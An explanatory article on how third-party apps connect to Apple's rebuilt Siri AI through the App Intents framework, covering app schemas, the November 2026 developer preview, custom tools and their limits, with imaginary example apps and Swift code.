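# How third-party apps connect to Siri AI through App Intents in iOS 27.3

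## Siri AI, App Intents and the November 2026 preview

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, Apple's assistant for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple Vision Pro headset. People speak or type a request in ordinary language, and Siri AI answers it or carries out a task, sometimes inside a third-party app (one not made by Apple). These apps connect to Siri AI through App Intents, a framework, or code library, that Apple supplies so developers can describe their apps' actions and content to the operating system.

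When Siri AI reached the public in September 2026, it worked mainly with the kinds of app for which Apple had written templates, called app schemas. On 3 November 2026 Apple opened a test program, the Siri AI Developer Preview, that lets any kind of app give Siri AI access to actions and content that fit no template.

### From announcement to preview

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and devoted most of the announcement to three abilities. With personal context, Siri AI draws on the user's messages, mail and photos to interpret a request, so someone can ask for the restaurant a friend recommended in a text. Onscreen awareness lets it use whatever is on the display. In Apple's example, a user with a message about a potluck dinner onscreen asks Siri what to bring, then has it add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI can also look things up on the web, such as the date of the next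 solar eclipse. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between a user's devices.

The models behind Siri AI are part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features in its systems. Some run on the device and others on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests that the device does not handle. Apple promises that these servers do not store users' personal data and that nobody, including Apple, can see it. A component called the system orchestrator gives Siri AI access to the Spotlight index (the system's catalogue of searchable content) and to what Apple calls the App Toolbox. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), Apple also used Google's Gemini models in training the models that power the assistant, whose overhaul it had repeatedly delayed.

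Developers could try Siri AI from the day of the announcement, in test versions of iOS 27, iPadOS 27, macOS 27 and visionOS 27. Public test versions were to follow in July, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

The finished systems came out on 14 September with Siri AI, which was still in beta and at first available only in English. Apple (2026) scheduled French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October. According to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026), users who installed iOS 27 still had to join a waitlist for Siri AI, and they needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, although iOS 27 itself runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11.

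Seven weeks later, on 3 November, the developer preview began with the first betas of the 27.3 systems. The public release of iOS 27 is a finished operating system that includes Siri AI as a beta feature, but the new connections for third-party apps are only in the iOS 27.3 beta, an unfinished system for developers.

### App Intents, app entities and App Shortcuts

The rest of the system cannot use an app's actions or data until the developer describes them. Developers do this with the App Intents framework, which predates Siri AI by several years and works on iOS 16 and later.

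An **App Intent** is a description, in an app's code, of one action that the system can run, with its parameters and its result. For example, the developer of an imaginary parcel-tracking app called Parcel Desk could write an App Intent named "Check Delivery". Its parameter is the parcel, its result is the expected time of arrival, and its code looks up that time. When the system runs the App Intent, the user doesn't have to tap through Parcel Desk's screens to find the answer.

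An **app entity** describes one kind of content that the system can find and pass to an action. In Parcel Desk, the obvious entity is the parcel, with a sender, a tracking number and a delivery status. The system needs this description to tell parcels apart and pass the right one to "Check Delivery". Apple's *App Intents*, the framework's reference documentation, gives the example of a music app, which might define entities for its songs and albums and an App Intent to play them. If a value comes from a short fixed list, such as "in transit" or "delivered", the developer can describe the list as an app enum.

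An **App Shortcut** is an App Intent that the developer has tied to set phrases, each of which includes the app's name. For example, Parcel Desk might supply the phrase "Check my delivery in Parcel Desk". Saying this to Siri runs the "Check Delivery" action, but asking "Has my package come yet?" doesn't match the App Shortcut. App Shortcuts are ready-made by the developer, unlike the automations that users build from several apps' actions in Apple's Shortcuts app. Voorhees (2026) explained in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, after attending Apple's online sessions for developers, that App Shortcuts were the main way for apps outside Apple's templates to work with Siri before the preview.

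The descriptions reach the system when the developer compiles the app, which converts its source code into a program that a device can run. Apple explains that during this step the compiler generates the information Siri and other features need to discover the app's intents and entities. The developer decides which intents and entities to include.

Siri is only one of the features that consult this catalogue:

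- The Shortcuts app offers an app's actions as steps in a user's automations.
- Spotlight, the system's search, can lead from a result straight to a piece of content in an app.
- Widgets, the small panels on a home screen, can run an action when the user taps a button in them. So can the controls in Control Center and Live Activities, which show the progress of something under way, such as a taxi ride.
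- The Action button on an iPhone, or an Apple Pencil, can trigger an action that the user has chosen for it.

Before it announced Siri AI, Apple had already advised developers, in an earlier edition of the documentation, to reuse their existing App Intents code for interactive widgets, controls and Live Activities.

Apple has tied App Intents more closely to Siri in stages, according to its change log, *App Intents updates*. In June 2024 Apple let app entities appear in Spotlight and published the first schemas for connecting an app's actions to Siri and Apple Intelligence. In November 2024 it added a way for an app to identify its on-screen content to Siri, but only if the content followed a schema. Apple removed that requirement in June 2025. The June 2026 updates, which accompanied Siri AI, largely concern what happens once an assistant runs actions on someone's behalf. Developers can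 now make an action reversible or let it continue in the background. An app can also record who owns a piece of content, so that the system asks for confirmation before a destructive action on shared content.

At WWDC26, Apple's annual developer conference in June, the App Intents engineer Michael Gorbach called the framework "the foundation for integrating your app with Siri and Apple Intelligence". Cassinelli repeated the remark in *App Intents Is The Foundation For Integrating Apps With Siri And Apple* because he thought even experienced developers might have missed how far the framework had grown beyond its original role of serving Shortcuts, widgets and the Action button. For the November preview, this means that a developer who has already described an action for a widget has done part of the work Siri AI requires.

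### What Apple announced on 3 November

The preview covers iOS 27.3, iPadOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 and visionOS 27.3. Apple does not list watchOS, although Siri AI also runs on the Apple Watch. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the announcement, in which Apple describes the preview as a way for "any developer" to integrate an app with Siri AI, and for any app to bring in its content and actions through App Intents.

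The largest change is to custom actions, which developers define without one of Apple's templates. People can ask in their own words, and Siri AI runs the matching action. Apple's three examples were checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. A delivery check only reads information, so a wrong answer does little harm. A misunderstood booking or order does more, because it commits the user to something, often a payment.

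In Parcel Desk, asking "Has my package come yet?" could now lead to the "Check Delivery" action even though the question matches no set phrase. The developer has to mark the App Intent as a tool so that Siri AI can choose it.

Apple introduced app skills for requests that take several actions. App skills are instructions that an app supplies to Siri AI for combining the app's actions, written in Markdown, a plain-text format.

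Apple also widened the range of content that Siri AI can find in the Spotlight semantic index, which the system can search by meaning as well as by exact words. Apple had already said in June that personal context would extend to third-party apps whose developers integrated them with Spotlight. In its June guide, Apple explained that developers would do this with templates called schemas. Entity schemas add an app's content to the index, and intent schemas let people act on that content. With the preview, Siri AI can bring up any entity in the index, whether or not it fits a schema, so Parcel Desk's developer does not have to find an Apple template that resembles a parcel.

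Apple began to put the same capabilities into its own apps. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) quotes the announcement at greater length. It lists fifteen apps: Mail, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Notes, Journal, Finder, Files, Preview, Photos, Music, Safari, Maps, Weather and Shortcuts. A user can ask Siri AI to find a coffee shop they visited last week or archive files that nobody has opened for over a year. Apple wrote that it had "started rolling out" these abilities, so some functions of these apps may not work with Siri AI yet.

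The timing surprised people who follow the framework closely. Apple usually saves changes of this size for WWDC in June, and the developer Greg Pierce wrote in a post that Tsai collected that he had not expected this one before the next conference. Viticci called it a major reversal for a mid-cycle update, since Siri AI had launched only two months earlier with a limited set of app types.

### Test access, and the work left to the app

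Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that the preview lets developers test the new integrations internally now, with App Store submissions opening in spring. EconoTimes (2026) also reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* that integrations for customers were a few months away. Someone who downloads a parcel app from the App Store in December 2026 therefore cannot yet use custom actions of this kind through Siri AI, even if the developer has already adopted them.

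Apple's phrase "any app" means that an app of any type may take part, not that Siri AI can open an arbitrary app and operate it as a person would. Viticci writes that any app can work with Siri AI as long as its developer modernises the app's App Intents and does the integration.

Suppose Parcel Desk has a button for redirecting a parcel to a neighbour, but its developer has written an App Intent for checking deliveries and none for redirecting them. Siri AI can then tell the user when the parcel will arrive. If the user asks it to send the parcel next door, it has no Parcel Desk action to run, even though the button is on the screen. Onscreen awareness lets Siri AI answer questions about what the display shows, but it does not supply the code that performs the redirection.

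An existing App Intent may not be enough either. If Parcel Desk's developer wrote "Check Delivery" years ago for a widget and has not touched it since, the action still works in the widget, but the developer has not marked it as a tool, so Siri AI cannot pick it in answer to a freely worded request. Similarly, the preview lets Siri AI find old parcels only if the app describes them as app entities and adds them to the Spotlight index, rather than keeping them only in its own database.

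## App schemas and the limits of Siri AI before iOS 27.3

Before iOS 27.3, Siri AI could run an app's action in response to a freely worded request only if the developer had described the action with an app schema. Apple had written schemas for messaging, photos, to-do lists and about ten other areas. Developers whose apps fell outside these areas spent much of the summer of 2026 trying to find out what Siri AI could do with their apps.

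### What an app schema is

An **app schema** is an Apple-defined template for one common action or kind of content that Apple has prepared Siri AI to understand. A template for an action specifies its parameters and result. Apple's reference page, *App schema domains*, gives the example of an email app. Once the developer applies the `.mail.createDraft` schema to one of the app's App Intents, the system can use that App Intent to create a draft, whatever the developer has named it.

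Developers apply a schema with a macro, a short marker that expands into longer code when they build the app. The three macros are `AppIntent(schema:)` for actions, `AppEntity(schema:)` for content and `AppEnum(schema:)` for fixed lists of values. An action with a schema is still an ordinary App Intent, so it also works in Shortcuts, Spotlight and widgets.

Apple groups the schemas into domains, each covering one area of activity, such as mail or photos. In the WWDC26 talk *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), Apple engineer Dan Niemeyer compared domains to contracts between an app and Siri. The developer supplies the actions in the agreed form, and Siri handles the language, including asking the user for missing details.

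### The domains in iOS 27.0

Apple's reference for the version 27 systems listed 23 domains in three groups:

| Group | Domains | Where the schemas work |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Audio, Calendar, Camera, Clock, Files, Mail, Maps, Messages, Notes, Phone, Photos, Reminders, System and in-app search | Siri AI and Apple Intelligence |
| Single-purpose | Assistant, Visual intelligence | One feature each: opening a voice-based app with the iPhone's side button in Japan, and showing an app's search results for what the camera sees |
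| Shortcuts-specific | Books, Browser, Journaling, Presentation, Reader, Spreadsheet, Whiteboard, Word processor | The Shortcuts app |

Only the thirteen primary domains work with Siri AI, as an answer in the Apple forum thread *Shortcut-specific domains?* confirmed. A spreadsheet app could therefore adopt every spreadsheet schema and still have no action that Siri AI could run.

Eleven of the thirteen domains share their names with Apple apps. In another thread, *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri*, a developer complained that the domains suited Apple's built-in apps and few others. The list supports this complaint, except for the search domain, which is not tied to one type of app.

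### An app that fits, and one that does not

The developer of an imaginary to-do app called Next Up can use the domain that Apple's *Reminders* describes. The domain has five schemas for actions: creating a list, creating a section, creating a reminder, updating a reminder, and deleting reminders.

The developer first describes the app's content, using the `reminder` schema for each task in Next Up and the `list` schema for each list. For the actions, the developer types `reminders_` in Xcode, Apple's programming software, and picks `createReminder` from the suggestions. Xcode then writes an outline of the App Intent with the required parameters in place. The developer still has to connect those parameters to the code Next Up already uses to save a task, and return the new task to the system as an app entity.

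After that, a user can say "Create a reminder called vote", one of Apple's example phrases. If the app also supports `updateReminder`, "Set the due date for this reminder to tomorrow" works too. The developer hasn't written either sentence into the app. Apple says the goal is to let people use the same phrases with any reminder app that supports the schema.

Even an app in a well-covered domain can have actions that no schema covers. Suppose Next Up also awards children points for finished chores. Its domain has no schema for points, so in iOS 27.0 Siri AI could tick off the chore for a parent but could not award the points when the parent asked in their own words.

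Parcel Desk, the parcel-tracking app from the previous section, fits the schemas less well, because no primary domain has one for a parcel or a delivery. Its developer could represent each parcel as a reminder due on the delivery day, but "Mark this reminder as completed" would then record the parcel as delivered even if it had not arrived. The search domain fits better. Parcel Desk could use it to let Siri AI search inside the app, though users still could not redirect a parcel by asking.

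In June, developers asked Apple's engineers about cases like these at the Apple Intelligence Group Lab, an online question session during WWDC26. Apple (2026) published summaries of the answers. The engineers told the maker of a time-tracking app, whose timers and calendar entries didn't quite match Apple's, that a partial match was worth adopting but that it was better not to force a poor fit. They told someone who managed a list of contacts that the schema for a person in a messaging app was close enough. Another developer pointed out that finance had no schema.

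It is hard to tell whether a schema partly matches an app or is being forced onto it. In the forum thread *App Intents + Siri AI*, a developer with the username J0hn described an app that organises pictures into "galleries". J0hn adopted the nearest schemas, which came from the Photos domain and use albums. The Shortcuts app then showed an action for the app's "Albums", even though the app has no albums.

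Even with this compromise, Siri would not run J0hn's actions in the first two betas of iOS 27, although J0hn had tested them with Apple's testing framework and could see them in Shortcuts. An Apple representative advised J0hn to check that the second beta had registered the actions, and to record a system log at the next failure so that the Siri engineers could see where it occurred. Because these were early test versions, the failure is weak evidence of how the finished iOS 27 behaves. The mislabelled albums, however, resulted from the schema itself.

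### The confusion of June 2026

Many developers already had App Intents that did not fit any schema, and they wanted to know whether Siri AI would use them. Soon after Apple's announcement, zulfishah raised the question in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, for an app with actions to create a tag and add tags to a contact. Another developer in the thread had searched Apple's material and found it ambiguous. According to one page of the documentation, Siri AI works "better" for App Intents with a known schema, which implies that it works to some extent without one.

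A third participant thought the talks made clear that the answer was no. The example was Apple's sample hiking app, whose main app entity is a trail. No domain covers trails, so a hiker could not ask Siri to compare two routes, and the developer could do nothing about it.

Apple staff gave conflicting replies. In the thread *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, a member of Apple's developer relations team wrote that Siri now recognised wording similar to an app's set phrases if the developer rebuilt the app with the latest tools. A developer replied that this was false and that the phrases still had to be exact.

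According to the developer quasistoic, writing in zulfishah's thread, Apple's engineers said repeatedly in a question session that Siri could discover an app's content without a schema but could take only actions that conformed to one.

The second point matches everything Apple has published since. The first is doubtful, at least for conversations with Siri. The developer who complained about the choice of domains had also tested TravelTracking, an Apple sample app whose landmarks are in the system's search index. "Find Mount Fuji in TravelTracking" returned nothing. "Find closest landmark in TravelTracking" returned a result, apparently because it was close to one of the app's set phrases. When the developer then asked Siri to text the landmark's description to a friend, Siri wrote something like "Niagara Falls is located in North America" instead of using the description stored in the app.

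The tester concluded that indexed content appeared in the device's search but not in conversation. The November announcement, as Tsai quotes it, supports that conclusion, since Apple presented Siri AI's access to every indexed entity as new. If the engineers meant that people could find the content through Spotlight, both they and the tester were right.

In July, the restriction briefly looked like it might be loosening. Cult of Mac's *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* reported that people testing the third beta of iOS 27 found Siri AI could read live data from a few electric car apps. The developer Max Weinbach asked about a Tesla's battery and got an answer through Tessie, an app from another company, but not through Tesla's own app. Jace Craft-Miller had similar success with Ford's official app. Siri AI asked for permission before accessing the app.

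At least one other tester could not reproduce the result, and Apple had not published a list of supported apps. Cult of Mac wrote that the feature "apparently" used App Intents. None of the domains covers cars, so it is unclear how these requests reached the apps. The reports showed Siri AI reading a battery level but not locking a car or starting to charge one, so they didn't contradict what quasistoic had heard about actions.

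### What App Shortcuts could still do

Apple's engineers recommended App Shortcuts, which use set phrases, for actions outside the schemas. In the thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, one engineer called them the best way to integrate such an action with Siri. An app can offer up to ten App Shortcuts, but the developer who asked the question already had more than ten actions and would have had to choose among them. According to another reply in the thread, actions with a schema do not count towards the limit.

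An App Shortcut can handle a request that needs several pieces of information. Jordan Morgan, who makes the basketball coaching app Elite Hoops, gives an example in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* (2026). A coach says "Add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri asks in turn for the team and the player's name, position and jersey number. App Shortcuts also work on the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, where Siri AI is not available.

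The coach cannot put all those details into the first sentence, though, or add "then open that team" at the end. To join the two steps, someone has to build an automation in the Shortcuts app beforehand. A developer in J0hn's thread also wrote that the set phrases failed about half the time during the beta.

Requests with changing values were another difficulty. The developer of an app that controls loudspeakers asked how to make "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4" work with Siri. Bass and treble settings change often, and no schema covers them. No one in the thread replied to the question.

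Apple also let developers of apps outside the schemas link on-screen content to app entities. Users could then ask about that content, even though Siri AI could not run the matching action. Quasistoic suggested a more roundabout solution but had not tested it. A developer could build a separate AI agent into the app and present it to Siri as someone the user can message. Siri AI would use the messaging schema to pass the request to the agent, which would carry it out.

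### Apple's case for fixed schemas, and the case against

About 45 minutes into the June lab, a developer asked why Apple had chosen hard-coded schemas over a more flexible design, such as skills written in Markdown, like those GPT and Claude use, that could refer to an app's own entities. Apple's engineers said they had deliberately traded flexibility for consistency and privacy. They said fixed schemas let the system guarantee a predictable and safe experience across apps, which would be harder with an open system of skills.

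An example from the WWDC26 talk gives the argument from consistency some support. Niemeyer adopted the schema for sending messages in a sample chat app, but Xcode stopped the build with an error because the app had no matching schema for drafting a message. Siri needs a draft when the user has to confirm a message before it is sent. Xcode could catch the gap because Apple had already decided which actions belong together in a messaging app, but Apple has no such list for parcels or basketball teams.

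The privacy argument is weaker. In the same lab, the engineers explained that apps do not run one another's actions, but make them available to a system-level orchestrator that coordinates them. Apple chose this arrangement for privacy and safety, but an orchestrator could coordinate apps' actions in the same way if developers had written the descriptions themselves.

Morgan objects to the domains because they leave out so many apps. The November post begins with "Domains were never going to work", and a footnote explains that apps are too varied to fit existing definitions. Apple wanted a Siri that understood what apps could do and a system broad enough for every kind of app. Morgan thinks Apple achieved neither for apps like Elite Hoops.

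*iOS 27, Your App, and Siri*, an earlier guide on Morgan's blog Swiftjective-C, recommends using a schema wherever one fits, because Apple has already trained Siri extensively on schemas. It doesn't offer a solution for apps that no schema fits.

Apple defended how well Siri AI worked with the apps it covered, while Morgan complained about how many apps it did not cover, so both could be right. The evidence on coverage favours Morgan. Apple could have added domains for finance, parcels and loudspeakers, but each would have needed its own templates, and Apple would have had to prepare Siri AI for each one separately. One developer on the forum said the schemas had barely changed in the two years since Apple introduced them.

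Apple also appears not to have regarded the June objections as permanent. Less than five months after the lab, it opened a preview with custom actions and Markdown skills, much as the developer had proposed. Viticci infers that Apple first had to make fundamental improvements to the software that plans Siri AI's actions. If so, Apple may have used fixed schemas in June partly because the more open system was not ready.

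### Schemas in iOS 27.3

Viticci writes that the limitation to certain kinds of app is "entirely going away". Voorhees reports that Apple is keeping schemas and still considers them developers' best option for getting Siri to respond, because Apple has already made sure they work.

Viticci describes which apps can connect to Siri AI, while Voorhees describes how reliably it will respond. Now that developers can mark custom App Intents as tools, apps no longer need a schema to connect, but schemas remain the option Apple has prepared and tested most thoroughly.

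For the two imaginary apps, the choice works out as follows:

- Next Up keeps `createReminder` and the other schemas for ordinary tasks. Its developer marks the action that awards points as a tool, since no schema exists for it.
- Parcel Desk has no suitable schema for checking or redirecting a delivery, so its developer makes both actions tools. The wording that describes them to Siri AI is now the developer's responsibility.

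Developers should be able to combine the two approaches in one app. Apple's engineers said in June that developers could mix schemas from several domains with App Intents and entities that had no schema.

Voorhees gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much more reliable a schema is than a well-described tool. Customers can't compare the two until the App Store starts accepting tools in the spring. Until then, Viticci's "entirely" applies only to developers testing the preview. People using released apps still depend on schemas for requests in their own words, and on App Shortcuts for much of the rest.

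J0hn's picture app is a harder case than Next Up or Parcel Desk because a schema exists and almost fits. With 27.3, J0hn could describe a gallery as a gallery and write custom actions for it. The app would no longer have to call its galleries "Albums", but it would lose the templates that Apple has prepared Siri AI to handle. The Photos schemas may still be worth using despite the wrong name if people mostly ask to see their pictures, but custom actions are better if they ask for things that only a gallery can do.

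## How Siri AI calls an app's own actions

In the 27.3 betas, a user can ask Siri AI for an action that no Apple template covers, in words the developer didn't specify. Before the app's own code runs, Siri AI has to identify which app the user means, pick one of its actions and find the values that action needs.

Apple's engineers explained much of this process in an online question session on 5 November 2026, two days after the preview opened. Gubarenko (2026) summarised their answers in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* and warned that the summary might contain inaccuracies.

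### What makes an App Intent a tool

A **tool** is an App Intent that the developer has marked so that Siri AI can choose it when users make requests in their own words. Apple's engineers also call it a Tool Intent. The name comes from "tool calling", a common AI technique in which a language model picks a function from a list and supplies its input values, and ordinary software then runs it. Voorhees compares Apple's design to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside software, which coding assistants such as Codex and Claude Code support.

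The same action can reach Siri in several ways, depending on what the developer adds to its description:

| Kind of action | What the developer adds | How a user reaches it through Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary App Intent | Nothing further | Only through an automation built in the Shortcuts app |
| App Shortcut | Set phrases that include the app's name | By saying one of the phrases |
| Schema action | One of Apple's schemas | In their own words, if the schema belongs to one of the thirteen primary domains |
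| Tool | A macro that marks the App Intent as a tool | In their own words, for any kind of action, while the app's tools are available |

One App Intent can be both an App Shortcut and a tool. The developer of Parcel Desk, the imaginary parcel-tracking app, has good reason to keep the set phrase "Check my delivery in Parcel Desk" after turning "Check Delivery" into a tool, because the phrase also works on a HomePod.

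According to Morgan, developers add a new macro to each action that Siri should be able to use. This macro is different from `AppIntent(schema:)`, which schema actions use. Morgan's post does not include the macro's name, so developers need to get it from the Apple guide the post links to, which covers bringing custom actions and content to Siri.

In outline, Parcel Desk's action could look like this in Swift, Apple's programming language:

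```swift
// Add Apple's tool macro to this App Intent.
struct CheckDelivery: AppIntent {
    static var title: LocalizedStringResource = "Check Delivery"
    static var description = IntentDescription(
        "Finds where a parcel is and when it will arrive.")

    @Parameter(title: "Parcel")
    var parcel: ParcelEntity

    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult & ReturnsValue<String> {
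        let status = try await courier.status(of: parcel)
        return .result(value: status)
    }
}
```

Everything below the comment is an ordinary App Intent. Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* includes a diagram of such an action, in which values go into a method called `perform` and a result comes out. Parcel Desk's method asks the courier for the parcel's status and returns a short text, such as "Out for delivery, expected at 16:10". An older version that returned only the arrival time would have been enough for a widget labelled "Arriving", but people will also ask Siri AI where a parcel is.

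### Why existing App Intents need an opt-in

Apple does not automatically turn an app's existing App Intents into tools. At the November session, a developer asked why even App Shortcuts needed an explicit opt-in. According to Gubarenko, the engineers answered that choosing a tool from natural language is a different problem from matching a set phrase. An action exposed automatically might work for obvious requests but fail for unusual wordings. Apple wants developers to mark each action themselves so that they test it before customers use it.

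For example, suppose Parcel Desk has an old App Intent called "Clear List", written for a widget button that removes delivered parcels from view. The title is clear enough next to a list of parcels, but Siri AI would have to interpret it without the list and might choose it when someone asks to cancel everything on order. The developer can prevent this by leaving "Clear List" out of the tools or by giving it a more precise title and description before including it.

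Because developers must opt in, an unmaintained app gains nothing from the preview. But the engineers described the code change as small, and developers who write better descriptions will probably avoid some wrong choices.

Anders Borum, a developer quoted in Tsai's post, welcomed the change but asked for a way to make an App Intent visible only to Siri AI. Borum wrote that one App Intent often works well as both a Shortcuts action and a tool, but that developers sometimes want a separate version for each. Tsai's post includes no reply from Apple.

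In Parcel Desk, for example, "Check Delivery" is most useful in Shortcuts if it returns a precise time that the next step can use, such as to set an alarm, but a fuller status is better for Siri AI. If the developer writes two versions, people who build automations may find two nearly identical actions in Shortcuts and have to guess which one they need.

### Which tools Siri AI can see

Suppose Parcel Desk's developer has marked three actions as tools: "Check Delivery", "Redirect Delivery" and "Report Missing Parcel". A user who is expecting a pair of shoes asks, "Where is my delivery?"

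Siri AI does not consider every tool of every app on the phone. An app's tools must first be available in what the engineers call Siri's context, meaning the information Siri AI has in front of it when it interprets the request. Gubarenko lists four situations that make them available:

- **The user names the app.** "Where is my delivery in Parcel Desk?" is enough.
- **The app is on screen.** The user has Parcel Desk open and asks the question without naming it.
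- **The app has an active Live Activity.** Parcel Desk is showing the courier's progress on the Lock Screen.
- **A search has returned one of the app's entities.** The user asks Siri AI to find the parcel from the shoe shop, and the result is a parcel from Parcel Desk.

Gubarenko gives these as examples, so there may be others. The next section explains how the app indexes its content, which determines how a parcel gets into the search results.

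Benjamin Mayo of the news site 9to5Mac, whom Tsai also quotes, gives an example of a request that works without the app's name. A passenger with a Live Activity from a ride-sharing app asks Siri to "change the ride address", and Siri matches the request to the app behind the Live Activity. With an App Shortcut, the passenger would have to remember which app they used.

Mayo writes that users can leave out an app's name "in many circumstances", so they may sometimes need it. Suppose the person waiting for shoes asks "Where is my delivery?" while Parcel Desk is closed and has no Live Activity. Siri AI may search the person's content and find the parcel, which would make Parcel Desk's tools available. If it finds an order confirmation in Mail instead, it may answer from the email, which could be several days old. Naming the app is still the safest way to get an answer from Parcel Desk.

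Once a conversation has started, the user should be able to continue without repeating the name. Morgan expects a coach who uses Elite Hoops, Morgan's basketball app, to be able to ask Siri for the team's "press break" plays and then have it email those notes to another coach. Morgan had not yet added the new macro when writing this, so the example describes what Apple designed the system to do, not a test result.

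#### When several apps could do the job

Siri AI uses different information to choose between apps depending on whether an action has a schema. For a schema action, it considers any app the user names and the user's history. Someone who asks for a new reminder may have both Apple's Reminders and Next Up, the imaginary to-do app. If they usually add tasks by tapping in Next Up, Siri AI doesn't automatically have a record of those taps. Apple's engineers advised developers to report such actions through the framework's `IntentDonationManager`. These reports, known as donations, help Siri AI learn which app the person prefers.

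Which custom tools Siri AI can use depends on the situations in the list above. If Parcel Desk is on screen and a rival parcel app is closed, only Parcel Desk's tools are available, unless the user names the rival or a search returns its content.

This reduces conflicts, but some remain. Two parcel apps could track the same pair of shoes, and a search could return an entity from each. According to Gubarenko, the engineers did not describe a way for users to set a default app for custom tools, as they can for web browsing. A user with two parcel apps may have to name the one they want each time.

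### How Siri AI chooses a tool

The person waiting for shoes now has Parcel Desk on screen, so Siri AI can use the app's three tools. Siri AI sends the request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Gubarenko reports that the request includes information about the tools and their parameters. For "Check Delivery", the useful information is the title, the description and the fact that the action needs a parcel.

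A model then matches the request to one of the tools. "Where is my delivery?" fits "Check Delivery" best. "It says delivered but nothing's here" should lead to "Report Missing Parcel". The two share no words, which is why a custom tool's description matters so much.

Apple's engineers said that Private Cloud Compute's architecture encrypts such requests and protects users' privacy. That protection covers Siri AI's processing of the request. Parcel Desk must also contact the courier to find the shoes, and what the courier records about that enquiry depends on the courier and the app.

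Tools don't work offline in the preview because every request that uses one involves the servers. On a plane without Wi-Fi, Siri can still do some tasks on the device, but it can't call "Check Delivery". The same App Intent can still run from a widget and show the last status Parcel Desk saved, if the developer has written it to do so.

#### The limit of 40 tools

An app can have at most 40 tools, according to Voorhees and Gubarenko. Gubarenko adds that Apple's engineers advised developers to offer only as many as people need for meaningful actions. Each tool should do one clear thing, such as searching for a product or adding it to a shopping cart.

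The limit the engineers described applies only to tools, not to all of an app's App Intents. TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), an AI-generated recap of the podcast *MacBreak Weekly*, describes it as a cap of about 40 "actions" per app, which could lead a developer to think that actions for widgets and Shortcuts count too.

On the podcast, Cassinelli suggested that developers treat their app's menu bar as a list of possible App Intents and start with those that people are likely to use through Siri. Choosing where to start matters for larger apps. The menus of a Mac drawing program can easily hold more than 40 commands, and many of them, such as nudging an object slightly to the left, are easier to use with a mouse than by voice.

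A fairly small app can run out of tools sooner than its developer expects. The engineers said that opening content generally requires a separate App Intent for each kind of content. Parcel Desk could therefore need three tools to let Siri AI open parcels, receipts and saved addresses. The engineers were unsure whether one of Apple's system schemas could handle all three and suggested that developers try it.

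A developer at the session asked whether adding more App Intents makes Siri worse at picking the right one. The engineers gave the limit and recommended testing whether Siri chooses reliably with the app's number of tools, their organisation and their descriptions. They did not say how quickly accuracy falls as the number of tools grows. An app with 40 tools is therefore within the limit, but only testing can show whether Siri picks the right tool as reliably as it would in an app with ten.

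### Filling in the parameters

"Check Delivery" has one parameter, the parcel. If Parcel Desk's screen shows only the shoes, Siri AI can take "my delivery" to mean the shoes. If the user is also waiting for a lamp, Siri AI has to find out which parcel they mean.

Tools can take several values from one sentence, which App Shortcuts handled poorly. With the existing Elite Hoops shortcut, Siri asks a coach for each detail of a new player, one at a time. Morgan expects that with a tool, the coach could say in one request that Maya is joining the Tigers as a point guard with number 12. Siri AI would fill in the four values, add Maya and then open the team, without the coach having to build an automation for the two steps.

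Tools can also accept free text, so Parcel Desk's user could ask for a redirected parcel to go "behind the blue bins" without choosing from a list of places. According to Gubarenko, Siri AI can infer units of measurement if the developer gives the parameters clear titles and descriptions. For example, "Parcel weight in kilograms" is clearer than "Weight", which could mean grams or kilograms.

This should help the developer who asked Apple's forum in June how to make "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4" work with Siri. A tool for that request needs parameters for the speaker, the setting and the level. It can then handle other speakers and levels without a fixed phrase for each combination.

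Several of an app's actions may use the same group of related values. A flight search, the engineers' example, might combine two airports, a date and a number of passengers. The developer can describe the group as a special kind of app entity that Siri AI creates from the user's words. Unlike a parcel, this entity doesn't have to exist in the app beforehand.

For requests about many items, the engineers recommended that one tool accept the whole group. For example, a user might ask Parcel Desk to hold six parcels until Monday. Siri AI has to call "Hold Delivery" six times if it accepts only one parcel, but only once if it accepts a collection. Apple added a type called `EntityCollection` for this purpose in June 2026. It passes on only the parcels' identifiers, so the app does not have to load every parcel's full details before it starts.

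### Running the action

Siri AI has now chosen "Check Delivery" and selected the shoes as the parcel. The `perform` method, which is part of the app's own code, runs on the device and requests the latest status from the courier. A widget or an automation would run the same code.

Parcel Desk doesn't have to appear on screen while this happens. The developer can put the action in an App Intents extension, a small program that comes with the app and runs its actions in the background. Gubarenko reports that extensions generally start faster than full apps. If the developer shares the action between the app and the extension, the system can use whichever is already running, or start the extension if neither is. The engineers didn't promise a specific response time.

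Some actions only make sense in the foreground. The developer guide *App Intents in iOS 27* repeats Apple's example of a web browser, which can save a bookmark in the background but has to be visible to open a new tab. Developers can specify which part of their software may run an action and whether it needs the foreground. For example, "Check Delivery" can run anywhere, but an action that opens a map of the courier's route needs the app itself.

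The action also runs only on the device where the user asked for it. If an iPhone app remotely controls a Mac app, Siri AI on the iPhone won't run the Mac app's App Intents. The engineers advised writing the actions for both platforms and having the apps pass commands between them. Parcel Desk's user would notice no difference when checking a parcel, since both versions can query the courier. But starting a video export on a Mac from the phone works only if the developer has built that connection.

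#### Actions that take longer

The courier's reply should take a few seconds. Other actions take much longer, and iOS traditionally gives a background action only about 30 seconds to finish. If the user asks Parcel Desk to download the customs papers for every parcel they received this year, the system might stop the download before it finishes unless the action gets extra time.

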